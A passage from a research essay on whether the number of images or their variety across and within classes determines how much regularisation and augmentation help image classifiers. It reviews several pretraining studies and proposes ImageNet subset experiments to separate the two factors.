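Cutting the total number of images to a quarter lowered the result by 6.5 to 8.4 points, while choosing between more classes and more images per class changed it by at most 2.3 points. Even that 2.3-point difference is doubtful, because elsewhere in the paper Huh and colleagues report a detection score of 54.6, not 52.5, for what appears to be the same set of 250 images from each of 1,000 classes. With that figure, the difference almost disappears.

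Other studies disagree about whether it is better to have more classes or more images per class. *Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation* (2014) found that adding classes was much more effective than adding images per class. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) describes the earlier conclusions as conflicting. In *Impact of base dataset design on few-shot image classification* (2020), the best way to divide 38,400 images depended on the target task, and many classes with very few images each worked best for recognising birds.

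A wider range of divisions helps to explain the disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training*, trained ResNet-18s on ImageNet subsets of 1,000 to 100,000 images, with between 2 and 1,000 classes. They then froze each network and trained a new last layer for each of six other tasks. For a given total, an intermediate number of classes worked best. They also derived an upper limit on the error of the form

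$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{B}{\sqrt{K}}+\frac{C}{\sqrt{N}}+D,$$

where n is the number of images per class and A, B, C and D depend on the tasks. Too few images per class make the first term large, and too few classes make the second large. With N fixed, the limit is lowest at $K = (B/A)\sqrt{N}$, so the best number of classes should double when the total quadruples. A study that compares only two divisions can therefore favour either one, depending on which side of the best value they fall.

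With 50,000 images, using the best number of classes tested instead of all 1,000 lowered the error by 1.4 to 5.8 points. Keeping all 1,000 classes and doubling the number of images lowered it by 2.6 to 10.3 points, and this helped more than reducing the number of classes on all six tasks. Part of that advantage may come from longer training, because 100 epochs on twice as many images means twice as many steps.

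Zhang, Wang and colleagues also kept the images fixed and changed only the labels, by grouping the images into different numbers of clusters. Results on the other tasks generally improved with more clusters. Finer labels can thus affect what a network learns, even when the variety of the images stays the same.

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, varied the diversity within classes by building 16 broad classes from ImageNet and drawing each from 4, 8 or 12 subclasses, while keeping the total number of images the same. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the networks to recognise animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. They measured effective robustness, which is how well a network does on cameras it was not trained on, compared with what its accuracy on familiar cameras would predict.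 The number of subclasses made no noticeable difference. Neither did having four times as many classes with a quarter as many images in each, at totals of 60,000 and 300,000 images. Reducing the total number of images lowered robustness.

This is evidence that quantity matters more than variety, but only over a narrow range, since a threefold change in subclasses is small next to the hundredfold change in classes between Imagenette and ImageNet. Ramanujan and colleagues also point out that the result can't hold for a dataset that repeats one image. Finally, effective robustness can stay the same while average accuracy falls, so it might not reflect a change in ordinary overfitting.

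Ramanujan, Zhang and their colleagues report no comparison of these subsets with and without augmentation. Two datasets can prepare a model equally well for another task and still differ in how much a regulariser improves accuracy on their own test images. The fixed-total experiments therefore make quantity a plausible explanation for the ImageNet contrast but don't test it.

### When variety helped only with augmentation

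One study changed both the variety and the number of training images, and its main result is evidence against the conjecture. In 2020, Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues trained a network to tell real photographs from computer-generated ones. Frank and Holz (2021), in *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, repeated the work and added runs without the original augmentation, which blurred and compressed half of the training images. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

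The full training set had 720,000 images in 20 categories, such as cats and horses, half of them real and half from a single type of generator. The test images came from 11 image-generating or image-editing systems, most of which produced none of the training images. The table gives the mean average precision over the 11 systems, in per cent.

| Categories in training | Without blur and compression | With blur and compression | Difference, in points |
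|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.4 | 84.3 | −6.1 |
| 4 | 91.2 | 90.0 | −1.2 |
| 8 | 92.1 | 90.0 | −2.1 |
| 16 | 90.7 | 91.8 | +1.1 |
| 20 | 89.7 | 93.8 | +4.1 |

Going from 2 to 20 categories raised the score by 9.5 points with augmentation but lowered it slightly without. The benefit of augmentation therefore grew as categories were added, whereas it should have shrunk if variety could replace augmentation. Frank and Holz suggest that augmentation kept the network from overfitting, so it could use the extra variety.

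Several details weaken this result. The larger sets apparently also had more images, so variety and quantity rose together again. In another experiment with two categories, the network scored 87.6% with augmentation and 86.4% without, so augmentation helped there, whereas it hurt in the table's first row. Frank and Holz also implemented the augmentation slightly differently from the original. A corrected version scored 91.4% with 20 categories, which reduces the gain from 4.1 points to 1.7. The four-category result without augmentation may be a mix-up, because on 10 of the 11 test systems its scores match those given elsewhere for eight categories.

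The task is also unusual. Blurring and compression can destroy the faint traces by which a detector recognises one particular generator, so the augmentation may have worked by preparing the network for unfamiliar generators. Every run used random crops and flips, so the experiment did not test the effect of basic augmentation. The result suggests that variety and augmentation can work together instead of replacing each other, but it is weak evidence about ordinary classifiers.

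### An experiment that would separate the factors

A direct test would use ImageNet subsets of equal size with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. ImageNet's smallest class has 732 training images, so about 700 is the most that can be taken from every class. The table shows the total number of images for each combination.

| Classes | 7 images per class | 70 images per class | 700 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
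| 10 | 70 | 700 | 7,000 |
| 100 | 700 | 7,000 | 70,000 |
| 1,000 | 7,000 | 70,000 | 700,000 |

The main comparison is between the three subsets of 7,000 images. Researchers would train the same network on each subset for the same number of steps, with and without each regulariser, and tune the learning rate and weight decay separately in each case. Because the subsets are the same size, the network would also make the same number of passes over each. If only the total number of images matters, a regulariser should remove a similar share of the errors on all three. If a variety of classes makes regularisers unnecessary, that share should fall as the number of classes rises. The column with 700 images per class would repeat the comparison between Imagenette and ImageNet, but with the same network throughout.

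These subsets still differ in difficulty, because choosing among 1,000 classes after seeing seven examples of each is much harder than choosing among ten after seeing 700. Using Ramanujan and colleagues' 16 broad classes would reduce this problem. Each class could have 720 images from one subclass, 240 from each of three, or 60 from each of twelve. The total would always be 11,520 images, split equally among the 16 labels, and only the variety within each class would change. Broader classes may still be harder to learn, but they would add much less difficulty than a hundredfold increase in the number of labels.

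The same images could also test the second reading of Imagewoof. With twelve subclasses in each broad class, researchers could label the 11,520 images with either 16 broad classes or 192 narrow ones. If regularisers helped more with the narrow labels, fine distinctions would matter in themselves, because the images would be identical.

Small test sets would make the accuracy estimates imprecise. Sixteen subclasses have only 800 public validation images, so an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Repeating the experiment with different random choices of subclasses would reduce this error and show whether the result depends on a few unusual classes.

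A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that makes this comparison, though one may exist. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' 2023 experiment comes closest. It already includes subsets of equal size with different numbers of classes, and equal training within each size. The main additions would be runs with and without each regulariser and a test on held-out images from the same classes.
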